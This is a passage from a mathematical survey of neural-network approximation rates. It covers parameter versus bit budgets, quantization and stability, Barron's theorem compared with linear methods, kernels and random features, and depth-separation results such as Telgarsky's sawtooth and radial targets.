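| Fixed size, Chinese remainder theorem | a fixed number | up to ε^(-2d/r)·log(1/ε) | up to ε^(-2d/r)·log(1/ε) |

The networks in the first three rows reach the metric entropy minimum of order ε^(-d/r) bits, up to a logarithmic factor, so they all have the exponent r/d when the budget is counted in bits. With W weights, the network in the third row has error at most exp(−c√W), where c is a positive constant that depends on r and d, yet it does not need fewer bits than the shallow network. The fixed-size construction has the fewest weights but the worst guarantee in bits.

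Fixed-size networks also lose their universality when their parameters are rounded. With 64-bit parameters, the EUAF network for ten inputs uses about 80 million bits. This is less than 7^10, or about 282 million, so the entropy bound shows that for some function with slope at most 1, every choice of these parameters gives an error of at least 1/14, or about 0.07.

Information about the target can also enter a model outside its weights, so a fair count has to include everything that changes with the target. Fan and colleagues describe a construction by Aleksandr Beknazaryan whose activation changes with the required accuracy, and a fixed ReLU network by Olivier Bournez and colleagues that receives an encoding of the target as part of its input. The pattern of connections can hold information too. In earlier work, Yarotsky improved the exponent-r/d rate by a logarithmic factor by choosing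 a different architecture for each target.

### Limits on precision and size

The most direct remedy is to include precision in the budget. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) does this for functions on [0, 1] with slope at most 1. The networks have width w and depth L, and each weight has b binary digits after the point. At very low precision, the worst-case error falls exponentially as b grows. At higher precision, it falls like a power of b, until more digits make no difference.

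The network stores about w²Lb bits, so its error is at least of order 1/(w²Lb). By the VC bound, the error is also at least about 1/(w²L²) at any precision. The two bounds meet when b is about L, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly where the improvement stops. Bit extraction has the same limit, because a decoder that extracts one digit per layer cannot use more digits than it has layers.

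In the middle range, the networks use memory optimally, up to a constant factor. Ou and colleagues also show how to convert a network with high-precision weights into a deeper one with low-precision weights that computes the same function and still uses memory optimally. Counting bits therefore does not penalise depth. But it makes the theory harder to apply, because a rate depends on width, depth and precision together. It also does not address whether an algorithm can find the weights.

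Limiting the size of the weights is not enough by itself, because a number between 0 and 1 can have infinitely many digits. Earlier bit-extraction networks had weights that grew exponentially with depth, but Ou and colleagues keep all weights between −1 and 1 and still obtain the fast rate, an error of order 1/(w²L² log w).

A fixed-size network with continuous activations, however, cannot be universal if its weights are bounded. The allowed weights then form a closed and bounded set, and the network's output depends continuously on them. The functions it can compute therefore form a compact set, which cannot be dense in the continuous functions.

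### Continuity and stability

We can instead restrict how a method chooses the weights. The continuity requirement discussed earlier limits the exponent to r/d but excludes many best approximations. It still allows very large changes in the weights, as long as they are continuous.

*Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, by Cohen, DeVore, Petrova and Wojtaszczyk, therefore requires the encoder and the decoder to be stable, meaning that each may magnify a change by at most a fixed factor γ. Bit extraction is far from stable. In the numerical example, changing the last digit of a weight changes the weight by 3^(-99) and the output by 0.0001 on some patch, so γ would have to exceed 10^43.

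As shown earlier, requiring stability does not worsen the exponent in the mean-square norm. Much less is known for other norms. For the uniform norm, the paper's general theorem gives methods with 26n parameters whose error is at most of order n^(3/2) times the best error with n bits, and these methods need a γ that grows like n^(3/4). If the best error with n bits falls like 1/n, this error bound grows with n.

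Simple methods can do much better for particular target classes than the general theorem guarantees. Joining a function's values at equally spaced points with straight lines is stable with γ = 1, and its error has the optimal order 1/n for functions with slope at most 1. In 2020 the paper left open whether stable methods reach the exponent s/d for all Sobolev and Besov classes when the error is measured in a norm other than the mean-square norm.

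Requiring stability excludes much less than requiring linearity. The paper gives an example from *compressed sensing*, the reconstruction of a long list of numbers from a few measurements. Suppose the list has N entries and we want a mean-square error within a constant factor of the best approximation that has only k nonzero entries. To guarantee this for every list, the number of linear measurements must be proportional to N, whereas stable nonlinear measurements need only k, up to logarithmic factors. Requiring stability keeps some of the large gains from nonlinear approximation while ruling out arbitrarily long codes in a single parameter.

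### Are the faster rates artefacts?

Cohen and coauthors do not find the faster ReLU rates surprising if the budget is only the number of parameters. The one-parameter curve described earlier does even better by that count, but finding the right point on it would be practically impossible. Siegel calls the numerical realisation of the faster rates "inherently unstable", and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect such networks to be hard to train with gradient methods. In this view, the exponent doubles only because a 157-bit weight and a one-bit weight each count as one parameter.

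Experiments have not refuted this view. Shen, Yang and Zhang report numerical advantages of EUAF over ReLU, and Fan and colleagues cite work from 2025 that trained fixed-size networks with a related activation. Such results can show that an activation is useful for some tasks, but not that training finds the long codes used in the proofs. Even with ideal training, a fixed-size network with ordinary floating-point weights could not reach arbitrary accuracy for every target.

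But depth does matter in these theorems. A shallow ReLU network would gain little from unlimited precision, because it has too few layers to decode the digits, and its exponent stays at r/d. A deep network can replace many separately stored values with a shared computation. The conversion by Ou and colleagues shows that this does not require long weights, since a deeper network with short weights can do the same work using the same order of memory.

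The exponent 2r/d therefore correctly measures what depth can do with a given number of exact real weights, but it is a misleading measure of memory or of how easy a model is to find. For functions known only to have r bounded derivatives, deep and shallow ReLU networks have the same exponent in bits, up to logarithmic factors. Depth can improve that exponent only if the targets have structure beyond ordinary smoothness.

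## How do polynomials, kernels and shallow networks compare?

Two approximation rates are comparable only if they refer to the same target class, the same norm and the same kind of budget. Comparisons often ignore the first condition. Polynomials with m coefficients have a worst-case error of order m^(-r/d) for functions of d variables with r derivatives, while *shallow* networks, with one hidden layer, have an error of order m^(-1/2) for a class that Andrew Barron introduced in 1993. These rates concern different functions, so they do not rank the methods, although Mao and Xu (2026) note in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that people often take the second rate as evidence that networks overcome the curse of dimensionality. A ranking would also need a lower bound for polynomials on Barron's class.

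A shallow network with m neurons, d inputs and an added constant has (d + 2)m + 1 parameters, while a polynomial with m terms has m. For fixed d, this difference does not change the exponent in the approximation rate, but with 100 inputs the network has about 102 times as many parameters as the polynomial.

### The absolute value and the square

Which method is better can depend on the target function. For |x| on [−1, 1], Bernstein found that the best polynomial of degree n has an error of about 0.28/n. Donald Newman discovered in 1964 that the error of rational functions, which are quotients of two polynomials, falls exponentially with √n, and Herbert Stahl later showed that it is close to 8·exp(−π√n) for large n. An error of 0.0001 requires a polynomial of degree about 2,800 but a rational function of degree about 13. Two ReLU neurons represent |x| exactly, because |x| = max{0, x} + max{0,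 −x}.

For x² on [0, 1] the order is reversed. A polynomial of degree 2 is exact, while a shallow ReLU network with one input can only produce piecewise-linear functions. Suppose we divide the interval into n equal pieces and join the values of x² at their ends. On a piece of width h, the line lies above the curve by at most h²/4, so the maximum error is 1/(4n²). Lowering the whole graph by half that amount reduces the error to 1/(8n²). Moving the breakpoints cannot improve on this, because some piece has width at least 1/n, and any line on that piece has a maximum error of at least 1/(8n²). An error of 0.0001 therefore requires 36 pieces. Deeper ReLU networks need far fewer units to approximate x² to high accuracy.

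We learn little about a method from a single target, however. For example, approximating |x| becomes trivial if we add |x| to the list of powers. A useful comparison needs a target class too varied for any short list of extra functions to cover.

### A basis chosen for the target

A linear method uses the same m functions for every target, while a nonlinear method can choose them to suit the target. It chooses from a *dictionary*, a large collection of candidate functions, and the closest approximation it can form by combining m of them is called the *best m-term approximation*.

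A simple example shows how much this choice can matter. Let the dictionary be an infinite list of orthonormal functions e₁, e₂, …, and let the targets be all sums c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … with |c₁| + |c₂| + … ≤ 1.

- If we fix any m functions, the squared lengths of the projections of e₁, e₂, … onto their span add up to at most m. Since the list is infinite, some of these projections are as short as we like. The worst error is therefore 1, however large m is.
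- If we can choose, we keep the m terms with the largest coefficients. Suppose that these coefficients have total size A. Each remaining one has size at most A/m, and together they have size at most 1 − A. The squared error is then at most A(1 − A)/m, which never exceeds 1/(4m), so the error is at most 1/(2√m).

The target with 2m coefficients equal to 1/(2m) has exactly this error. Xu (2023) uses this target in *Shallow Neural Network Approximation* to show that no rate faster than m^(-1/2) holds for every dictionary.

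A shallow network is also an m-term approximation. Its dictionary contains all neurons σ(w·x + b), and training can adjust the weights w and bias b as well as the coefficients.

### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered functions that are superpositions of waves,

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

Here ω is a vector of d frequencies and |f̂(ω)| is the strength of the wave with those frequencies. The theorem requires a finite value of

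C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

so strong waves must not have very high frequencies. The theorem measures the error in the mean-square norm, the square root of the average squared gap, over a ball of radius r and for any probability distribution of the inputs. For every m and every sigmoidal activation, some network with m neurons and an added constant has an error of at most 2rC_f/√m. A note that Barron added in proof halves this bound for sigmoids with values between 0 and 1.

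With rC_f = 1, the better bound guarantees an error of 0.01 with 10,000 neurons, whether there are three inputs or 3,000. Barron gives an example where C_f is at most 1 although the input is an entire signal over time, and so has infinitely many dimensions.

The proof finds the neurons by random sampling:

1. The network's added constant supplies f(0). The rest of the target is an integral of real waves, f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω, where θ(ω) is the phase of each wave.
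2. The function |ω||f̂(ω)|/C_f is nonnegative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability distribution over frequencies. Under this distribution, f(x) − f(0) is the average of the waves (C_f/|ω|)[cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)].
3. Each of these waves varies only in the direction of ω, and its slope is at most C_f. Across the ball, a distance of 2r, a fine staircase can follow it with steps whose heights add up to at most 2rC_f. Averages of single steps of height 2rC_f or −2rC_f can therefore come as close to f − f(0) as we like.
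4. Draw m such steps independently and take their average. Its expected value at each input is f(x) − f(0), up to an error that we can make negligible. A single step has variance at most (2rC_f)², so the average has variance at most (2rC_f)²/m.
5. This bounds the expected squared error over all random draws. At least one draw must be as good as the expectation, and it gives a network with m neurons.
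6. Steep sigmoids replace the steps.

The number of inputs does not affect step 4, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the country's population. Barron credits the sampling lemma to Bernard Maurey. The distribution in step 2 depends on f, so different targets generally lead to different neurons.

This rate does not rely on long codes stored in the weights, as the fast rates of very deep networks do. With the logistic sigmoid, the rate still holds with inner weights of order √m·ln m. For shallow networks with activation max{0, z}^k, Mao and Xu calculate that the number of bits per parameter only needs to grow like log m.

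### Barron's lower bound for fixed bases

Barron also proved that linear methods do much worse on the same class. For targets on the unit cube with C_f ≤ C, linear combinations of any m fixed functions have a worst-case error of at least a constant times (C/d)·m^(-1/d), again in the mean-square norm.

The difficult targets are the cosines cos(2πk·x), where k is a list of d nonnegative whole numbers that add up to at most n. We choose n just large enough to give at least 2m cosines, which are orthonormal after scaling. When 2m orthonormal functions are projected onto a space of dimension m, the squared lengths of the projections average at most 1/2, so at least one function has a squared distance of at least 1/2 from that space. Each cosine belongs to the class once we multiply it by C/(2πn), so the worst error is at least C/(4πn). There are exponentially many cosines of similar frequency,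 and a fixed basis would have to include most of them.

On the cube, both bounds hold if C_f uses |ω₁| + … + |ω_d| in place of r|ω|. For C = 1 they give:

| Inputs d | Error | Fixed functions needed, at least | Network parameters that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | about 9,700 | 120,001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | about 2.5 × 10^12 | about 12 million |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 1.3 × 10^10 | about 1 million |

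The two bounds in the first row do not show which method is better. In the other two rows, no polynomial basis, Fourier basis or fixed grid can do as well as the network. The rate m^(-1/2) is faster than m^(-1/d) only with three or more inputs.

### Sharper rates

Yuly Makovoz improved the exponent to 1/2 + 1/(2d) in 1996 for neurons that are steps. Jason Klusowski and Barron reached 1/2 + 1/d for the ReLU in 2018. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, then found the exponent

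1/2 + (2k + 1)/(2d)

for the activation max{0, z}^k, where k = 0 means the step and k = 1 the ReLU.

These rates use a target class tailored to the activation. The class measures a target's complexity by its *variation norm*, which is the smallest total size of the coefficients needed to represent the target as a weighted sum of neurons with normalised weights, in the limit of infinitely many neurons. For one input and the ReLU, Xu shows that a finite variation norm means the target's slope has finite total change. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at a single point, and the slope of x² on [0, 1] changes by 2 gradually, so both have a moderate norm.

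The improvement comes from the fact that neurons with similar weights compute similar functions. Siegel and Xu divide the d-dimensional set of neuron parameters into m cells and approximate each neuron by a combination of a few fixed neurons from its cell. This leaves a remainder of order m^(-s/d) for each neuron, with s = k + 1/2. They then apply Barron's sampling argument only to these remainders, which reduces the error by another factor of √m.

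Without the sampling, the same construction is a linear method with exponent s/d. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) proves that linear methods cannot improve on this exponent, and that networks with bounded coefficients cannot improve on theirs. Choosing the neurons for each target therefore adds exactly 1/2 to the exponent. For the ReLU this means:

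| Inputs d | Exponent, linear | Exponent, network | Budget growth to halve the error, linear | Budget growth to halve the error, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | × 1.6 | × 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | × 102 | × 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.515 | × 1.2 × 10^20 | × 3.8 |

The exponents are higher for larger k, but the target class also becomes smaller as k grows, so they do not show that a squared ReLU is better than a ReLU. Much smoother targets allow rates up to m^(-(k+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. For the ReLU with ten inputs, Xu's condition for this rate replaces |ω| in Barron's integral with roughly |ω|^17. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the rate m^(-(k+1)) cannot be achieved if the coefficients have bounded total size or the target is not smooth enough.

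### The inverse theorem

Weinan E, Chao Ma and Lei Wu proved a converse in 2019. Suppose a sequence of shallow ReLU networks with normalised inner weights converges to f, and the total size of each network's coefficients is at most M. Then f has a variation norm of at most M.

To see why, we can treat each network as a distribution of positive and negative mass over the set of possible neurons, with total mass at most M. After normalisation, the set of neurons is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of the distributions converges, and the limit represents f.

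Bernstein's theorem for polynomials assumes a rate, but this theorem for shallow networks assumes only that networks with bounded coefficients converge to the target. The direct theorem then shows that their error can fall at a rate of at least m^(-1/2). If the error of the best networks falls more slowly, as it can for some continuous functions, their coefficients must grow without limit.

Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, warns that "Barron space" can mean two different classes, the functions with finite C_f or the functions with an infinite-width representation. A finite C_f guarantees such a representation with step activations but not with ReLUs. For ReLUs, it is sufficient that the integral defining C_f remains finite when |ω| is replaced by |ω|².

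### Kernels and random features

A kernel method approximates the target by a combination of functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₘ). Each function is typically a bump around its *centre* xᵢ. The centres are often the data inputs, and the method chooses them without regard to the target's values. The method is therefore linear, and Barron's lower bound applies to it for any kernel.

For ordinary smoothness, kernels do as well as polynomials. Mao and Xu quote the exponent r/d for a family of kernels of limited smoothness. This result assumes evenly spread centres and targets whose smoothness r lies between d/2 and a limit that depends on the kernel. Xu points out that polynomials and kernels also have the rate m^(-1/2) once r is about d/2, which means about 50 derivatives for 100 inputs.

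A *random-feature* method is a shallow network whose inner weights come from a fixed probability distribution p, so only the output weights depend on the target. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed in 2008 that this can also give the rate m^(-1/2). Suppose the target is an average of a(w, b)σ(w·x + b) over p, where |a| ≤ A and |σ| ≤ 1. If we draw m neurons from p and give each the output weight a(w, b)/m, the error in the mean-square norm is typically at most about A/√m.

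This is Barron's sampling argument, except that p must be the same for all targets. E, Ma and Wu showed that the class of functions with an infinite-width representation is the union of the kernel classes over all distributions p. A random-feature method has a good guarantee for one of these classes, whereas a network with trainable inner weights can use whichever distribution suits the target. Every random draw gives m fixed functions, so the worst error over Barron's whole class is still at least of order m^(-1/d). Schavemaker analyses random inner weights whose distribution depends on the target. This covers more functions but requires knowing something about the target before drawing the weights.

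The inner weights can also be evenly spread instead of random. Mao and Xu report that such networks with activation max{0, z}^k have the exponent 1/2 + (2k + 1)/(2d) for targets of smoothness (d + 2k + 1)/2. Fully adjustable networks have the same exponent on a larger class of targets. For the ReLU (k = 1) and ten inputs (d = 10), the evenly spread weights require targets of smoothness 6.5.

### Do shallow networks escape the curse of dimensionality?

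Schavemaker argues that Barron functions only appear to escape the curse of dimensionality. Classical exponents are smoothness divided by d, so we would expect the rate m^(-1/2) for functions with about d/2 derivatives. Barron functions need not have that many in the usual sense, but Schavemaker constructs a different scale of smoothness, suited to shallow networks, and shows that every Barron function is smooth on that scale.

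Mao and Xu reach a similar conclusion by counting bits. By metric entropy, b bits can encode the class of functions with bounded variation norm to within an error of order b^(-1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)). The exponent is the same for functions of smoothness (d + 2k + 1)/2. Mao and Xu therefore attribute dimension-independent rates to the limited complexity of the target class rather than to a better architecture.

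This explains why a fast rate is possible, but not which methods achieve it. The smooth functions with this exponent can be approximated by evenly spread neurons with coefficients of bounded total size. By the inverse theorem, their variation norm is also bounded, so they belong to the larger class of functions with bounded variation norm. Linear methods are essentially as good as networks on these smooth functions, but their exponent drops to (2k + 1)/(2d) on the whole class. The entropy exponent and the exponent of networks stay the same, so choosing the neurons to suit the target is a real advantage on the larger class.

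For other classes of functions, linear methods can have exponents that do not depend on d. *Sparse grids*, for example, combine piecewise-linear functions on coarse and fine grids, and they suit targets with bounded mixed derivatives up to second order in each variable. According to Mao and Xu, a sparse grid with m parameters has error at most of order m^(-2)·(log m)^(3(d−1)). But with ten inputs the logarithm is raised to the 27th power, and Barron thought a milder logarithmic factor was enough to make a related method impractical at around ten dimensions.

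If we assume only that the target has r bounded derivatives, shallow networks suffer from the curse of dimensionality, as polynomials do. *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks* quotes the general form of Maiorov's theorem, by which the worst-case error of sums of m ridge functions in d inputs is exactly of order m^(-r/(d−1)) for every whole number r. For polynomials with m coefficients, the order is m^(-r/d). With r = 1 and ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of ridge functions by 512 and the number of polynomial coefficients by 1,024. Mukherjee and Talukdar credit Hrushikesh Mhaskar with showing in 1996 that shallow networks achieve the optimal order for such classes, so they are as good as polynomials there.

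A greedy algorithm can achieve Barron's rate by adding neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that best matches the remaining error. But each step requires a search over all possible neurons. In 1993 Barron knew of no algorithm that provably does this in time polynomial in the number of inputs, and thirty years later Xu wrote of an apparent "algorithmic curse of dimensionality".

The usefulness of Barron's theorem also depends on which targets have a small C_f. C_f is finite on any ball if the target has continuous derivatives up to order ⌊d/2⌋ + 2, but that is a strong assumption when d is large. Many less smooth functions also have a finite C_f, as do sums of such functions and, under a mild extra condition, their products. The Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2) has C_f ≤ √d. For ReLU networks, Xu lists a version of the theorem with roughly √|ω| in place of |ω|. *Barron Smoothness for Layers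 in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes whether the Barron smoothness assumption can be weakened as an open problem.

Barron notes that C_f, even when finite, is often exponentially large in d, particularly for functions that depend only on the distance from the origin. C_f can also overstate how hard a target is to approximate. A single step neuron can compute a majority vote over d yes-or-no inputs, but the sum of the absolute values of the vote's Fourier coefficients on those inputs grows faster than any power of d.

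For other targets, the large constant reflects a real difficulty. One example has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, grouped into 50 pairs. The target is 1 if the number of pairs with two ones is even and −1 if it is odd. All 2^100 Fourier coefficients have size 2^(-50), and Barron's constant for this expansion is about 1.8 × 10^17. The theorem guarantees an error below 1 only with more than 3 × 10^34 neurons, although the zero function has error 1 and there are only about 10^30 possible inputs. András Hajnal and colleagues proved in 1993 that, for this type of target, networks with one hidden layer of step neurons and moderate whole-number weights need exponentially many neurons. With two hidden layers, 100 neurons are enough. Fifty detect the pairs with two ones, and the other 50 determine whether the number of such pairs is even or odd.

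## What does depth add to the rate?

One hidden layer is already enough for universality, so universality gives no reason to add more. Extra layers can help only by reducing the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy, as in the example with 50 pairs of inputs, and only rates can measure that reduction. Depth below means the number of hidden layers. Many papers also count the output as a layer, and some count the input too, so they may call a network with one hidden layer "depth 2" or "depth 3".

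### Squaring by repeated folding

As shown earlier, approximating x² on [0, 1] by n linear pieces leaves an error of at least 1/(8n²), and with one hidden layer each ReLU neuron adds at most one piece. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* produces a similar piecewise-linear function with far fewer neurons by composing the *tent function*

g(x) = 2x for x ≤ 1/2, and g(x) = 2(1 − x) for x > 1/2.

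Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the tent function g(x) = 2·max{0, x} − 4·max{0, x − 1/2} on [0, 1]. As x goes from 0 to 1, g(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so g(g(x)) has two teeth. Applying g s times gives a sawtooth gₛ with 2^(s−1) equal teeth.

1. Let fₛ join the values of x² at 2^s + 1 equally spaced points by straight lines. The first of these functions is f₀(x) = x.
2. Passing from fₛ₋₁ to fₛ lowers the graph at the midpoint of every piece by the familiar gap h²/4, where h is the width of the piece. This amount is 4^(-s).
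3. The amount is the same on every piece because x² has a constant second derivative. The correction is therefore a row of equal teeth, gₛ(x)/4^s.
4. Adding up the corrections gives fₖ(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₖ(x)/4^k, with a maximum error of 2^(-2k−2).

For x = 0.3, the first five sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The formula with k = 5 gives 0.09023, while the correct square is 0.09. The maximum error for k = 5 is about 0.00024.

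Each hidden layer needs two neurons for the next sawtooth and one to carry the running total, except that the first layer needs only two in all. The whole network has k hidden layers and 3k − 1 neurons. With one hidden layer, the same accuracy takes about 2^(k−1/2) neurons:

| Compositions k | Maximum error | Neurons in the deep network | Neurons needed with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00024 | 14 | at least 22 |
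| 10 | 2.4 × 10^-7 | 29 | at least 724 |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10^-13 | 59 | at least 741,455 |

At the accuracy in the first row, which is enough for many purposes, depth saves only eight neurons. The saving becomes large when we want many correct digits. A few extra layers reduce the shallow network's disadvantage but do not remove it. With H hidden layers, approximating any nonlinear function with two continuous derivatives takes at least a constant times ε^(-1/(2H)) neurons, compared with about log(1/ε) for x² when the depth can grow as ε shrinks.

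### From squares to smooth functions

A network that can square can also multiply, because

xy = 2·[((x + y)/2)² − (x/2)² − (y/2)²].

For x and y between 0 and 1, three copies of the 14-neuron network compute the product xy to within 0.001, and the result is exactly zero if either input is zero. Repeated multiplication gives powers, which combine into polynomials, so the number of neurons needed to approximate any fixed polynomial to within ε grows only like log(1/ε).

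To approximate a target with r bounded derivatives and d inputs, the construction places overlapping bumps that add up to 1 everywhere on a grid with spacing 1/N. It multiplies each bump by the target's Taylor polynomial of degree r − 1 at that grid point and sums the results, with an error of order N^(-r). Each bump is a product of d piecewise-linear functions of one variable, so every term is a product of at most d + r − 1 simple factors. At most 2^d bumps are nonzero at any input, and the other terms add no error because multiplication by zero is exact. To reach error ε, the network needs depth of order log(1/ε) and about ε^(-d/r)·log(1/ε) weights, so with W weights the error falls as W^(-r/d), up to a logarithmic factor.

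This network consists of many small networks side by side. A fully connected network of the same width would have roughly the square of the original number of weights. In *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, Tang (2025) rearranges the construction to reduce its width to order ε^(-d/(2r)). A fully connected network then needs no more weights than the original, up to a constant factor.

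Depth removes a limitation of the ReLU, because ReLU networks with few layers have too few linear pieces to follow a curved target closely. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* proves that deeper networks have an advantage over those with H hidden layers, but the proof requires r > 2Hd. For ten inputs and one hidden layer, the target must have more than 20 derivatives. With a suitable smooth activation, one hidden layer already reaches the exponent r/d, as do polynomials. Ordinary smoothness is therefore a weak argument for depth, and stronger arguments need other kinds of target functions.

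### Telgarsky's sawtooth

Telgarsky (2016) proved in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that for every k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons can compute a function that is hard for shallower networks to approximate. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons has an average absolute error of at least 1/64 over the unit cube. The function is a sawtooth, the tent function composed k³ + 4 times and applied to the first input.

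The proof counts how often a function crosses the value 1/2:

1. The tent function composed s times crosses 1/2 exactly 2^s times, at evenly spaced points.
2. A sum of piecewise-linear functions has at most as many pieces as its terms have together, and applying the ReLU at most doubles the number of pieces. Along any line, a network with l hidden layers and m neurons in total therefore has at most (2m/l)^l pieces. It crosses 1/2 at most once per piece and once per break between pieces.
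3. Suppose the network crosses 1/2 at most a quarter as often as the target. Between two of its own crossings it stays on one side while the target keeps switching. It is therefore on the wrong side for about a quarter of the target's teeth and gaps, and its error there is at least the target's distance from 1/2.

In step 2 the number of layers is in the exponent and the number of neurons is in the base. Adding neurons to a layer adds oscillations, while composing layers multiplies them.

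The theorem's bound of 2^k neurons is modest because the theorem covers a very general class of activations. For k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 neurons, and the theorem rules out shallower networks only up to 1,024 neurons. For the ReLU, however, the count in step 2 rules out shallower networks with up to 2^(k²) neurons. With k = 4, the deep network has 136 layers and 204 neurons, and the count rules out four-layer networks with up to 65,536 neurons.

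### One additional layer

Telgarsky compares depths that are far apart, but Eldan and Shamir (2015) showed in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that going from one hidden layer to two can exponentially reduce the width needed. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they construct a probability distribution over inputs and a target with values between −2 and 2. A network with two hidden layers computes the target with width at most a constant times d^(19/4). Every network with one hidden layer and width at most c·e^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant. The result allows arbitrarily large weights and covers ReLU, sigmoid and step activations.

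The target is approximately *radial*, meaning that it depends almost only on the distance |x| from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can easily exploit this. Its first layer approximates the squares of the inputs, whose sum is |x|², and its second layer applies a function of one variable to that sum.

A network with one hidden layer is a sum of ridge functions. Each ridge function varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a line through the origin. Weighting the error by the input distribution thickens these lines into tubes. In high dimensions, the tubes cover a negligible part of a sphere of large radius unless there are exponentially many of them. A rapidly oscillating radial target has its Fourier transform spread evenly over such spheres, so most of the transform lies outside the tubes.

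Eldan and Shamir chose the input distribution to suit their proof. Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, proved a similar result for ordinary Gaussian inputs and verified it in the proof assistant Lean. Their target function is sin(4π√d·|x|²), where d is the number of inputs. For a small fixed error, a width of order d^(7/2) is enough with two hidden layers, while a network with one hidden layer and weights of at most order d needs a width of at least order 2^(d/4)/d². If all the unspecified constants were 1, the lower bound for one hidden layer would exceed the upper bound for two only from about 160 inputs.

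For larger depths, the problem remained open for a decade. Safran (2026) proved in *Every Layer Counts* that each additional layer can save exponentially many neurons. For every H ≥ 1, some target with slope at most 1 and values in [0, 1] needs only width of order d⁴ with H + 1 hidden layers. With H hidden layers, any network of width up to 2^d/(2dH) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on this target. The inputs in this theorem lie exponentially far from the origin, and rescaling them to a bounded region would make the target's slope exponentially large.

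### Do practical targets look like this?

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) notes that Telgarsky's sawtooth has a slope of exactly 2^k after k compositions. The 204-neuron example uses 68 compositions, so its slope is about 3 × 10^20. Each composition doubles the input or its distance from 1, which shifts the binary digits by one place. An input stored with 53 binary digits after the point has none left after 68 shifts, so the sawtooth is 0 at every such input.

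Targets like the sawtooth are also rare among those that deep networks might have to fit. Telgarsky shows that if we label somewhat more than k⁹ points at random, a network with the deep architecture will very probably misclassify at least a quarter of them, whatever its weights. The same architecture can fit the sawtooth's labels on about 2^(k³) points only because they follow such a regular pattern.

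The radial targets are less extreme but still oscillate quickly. In the Gaussian example with 100 inputs, |x| is typically about 10, and the sine completes a full cycle whenever |x| changes by 0.0025. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) showed that when a radial target's slope stays below a fixed constant, one hidden layer can reach any fixed accuracy with a number of neurons polynomial in d. For fixed d, a number polynomial in 1/ε is enough, but no bound polynomial in both can hold for all such targets. The earlier exponential gaps therefore required the slope or the accuracy to grow with the number of inputs.

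Whether a target with bounded slope requires a second hidden layer also depends on the input distribution. Safran cites a result by Daniel Hsu and colleagues that, for inputs spread uniformly over the cube [−1, 1]^d, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every such target, radial or not, to any fixed accuracy. But *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024), a later paper with the same main title, proves that on a ball of radius 1, two hidden layers can be exponentially more efficient than one for a target with bounded slope. According to Safran, the lower bound there assumes that the shallow network's weights are at most exponentially large.

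This may be hard to extend to greater depths. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed that proving an exponential gap between sufficiently large fixed depths, for well-behaved targets and inputs, would settle long-standing open problems about circuits of threshold gates. Safran's theorem avoids this obstacle only because its inputs are so far from the origin. The lack of such a theorem for ordinary targets is therefore only weak evidence that depth does not help approximate them.

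Some familiar functions benefit from depth. In *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) show that for natural classes of polynomials in n variables, the number of neurons needed grows linearly with n in deep networks but exponentially with one hidden layer. They also give evidence that with k hidden layers the growth is exponential in n^(1/k), so a depth of order log n may be enough to avoid exponential growth. For smooth activations such as tanh, *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves a separation between constant and logarithmic depth by approximating the constant-depth network with a polynomial. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, lower bounds like Telgarsky's concern only the best possible network, and do not show that training finds the efficient deep one.

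### A tree of small functions

Products and radial functions are *compositional*, meaning we can compute them in stages that each combine only a few numbers. For compositional targets, the number of inputs to each stage can replace d in the exponent of the rate.

Take a target with eight inputs that has the form of a binary tree:

f(x) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

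Suppose that all inputs and outputs of the seven functions lie in [0, 1], and that no output changes by more than the larger of the changes in its two inputs. If we replace every hᵢ by an approximation with error δ, the errors accumulate as follows:

1. The outputs of h₁ to h₄ are wrong by at most δ.
2. The functions h₅ and h₆ receive inputs that are wrong by at most δ, which changes their outputs by at most δ. Their own approximation adds another δ, for a total of 2δ.
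3. In the same way, the output of h₇ is wrong by at most 3δ.

To get a total error of 0.01, we need δ = 1/300. We can achieve this for each of the seven functions with a 150 × 150 grid and one constant per cell, which takes 157,500 numbers in total. If we ignore the tree and put a grid on all eight inputs, we need 50 cells per side, or about 3.9 × 10^13 numbers.

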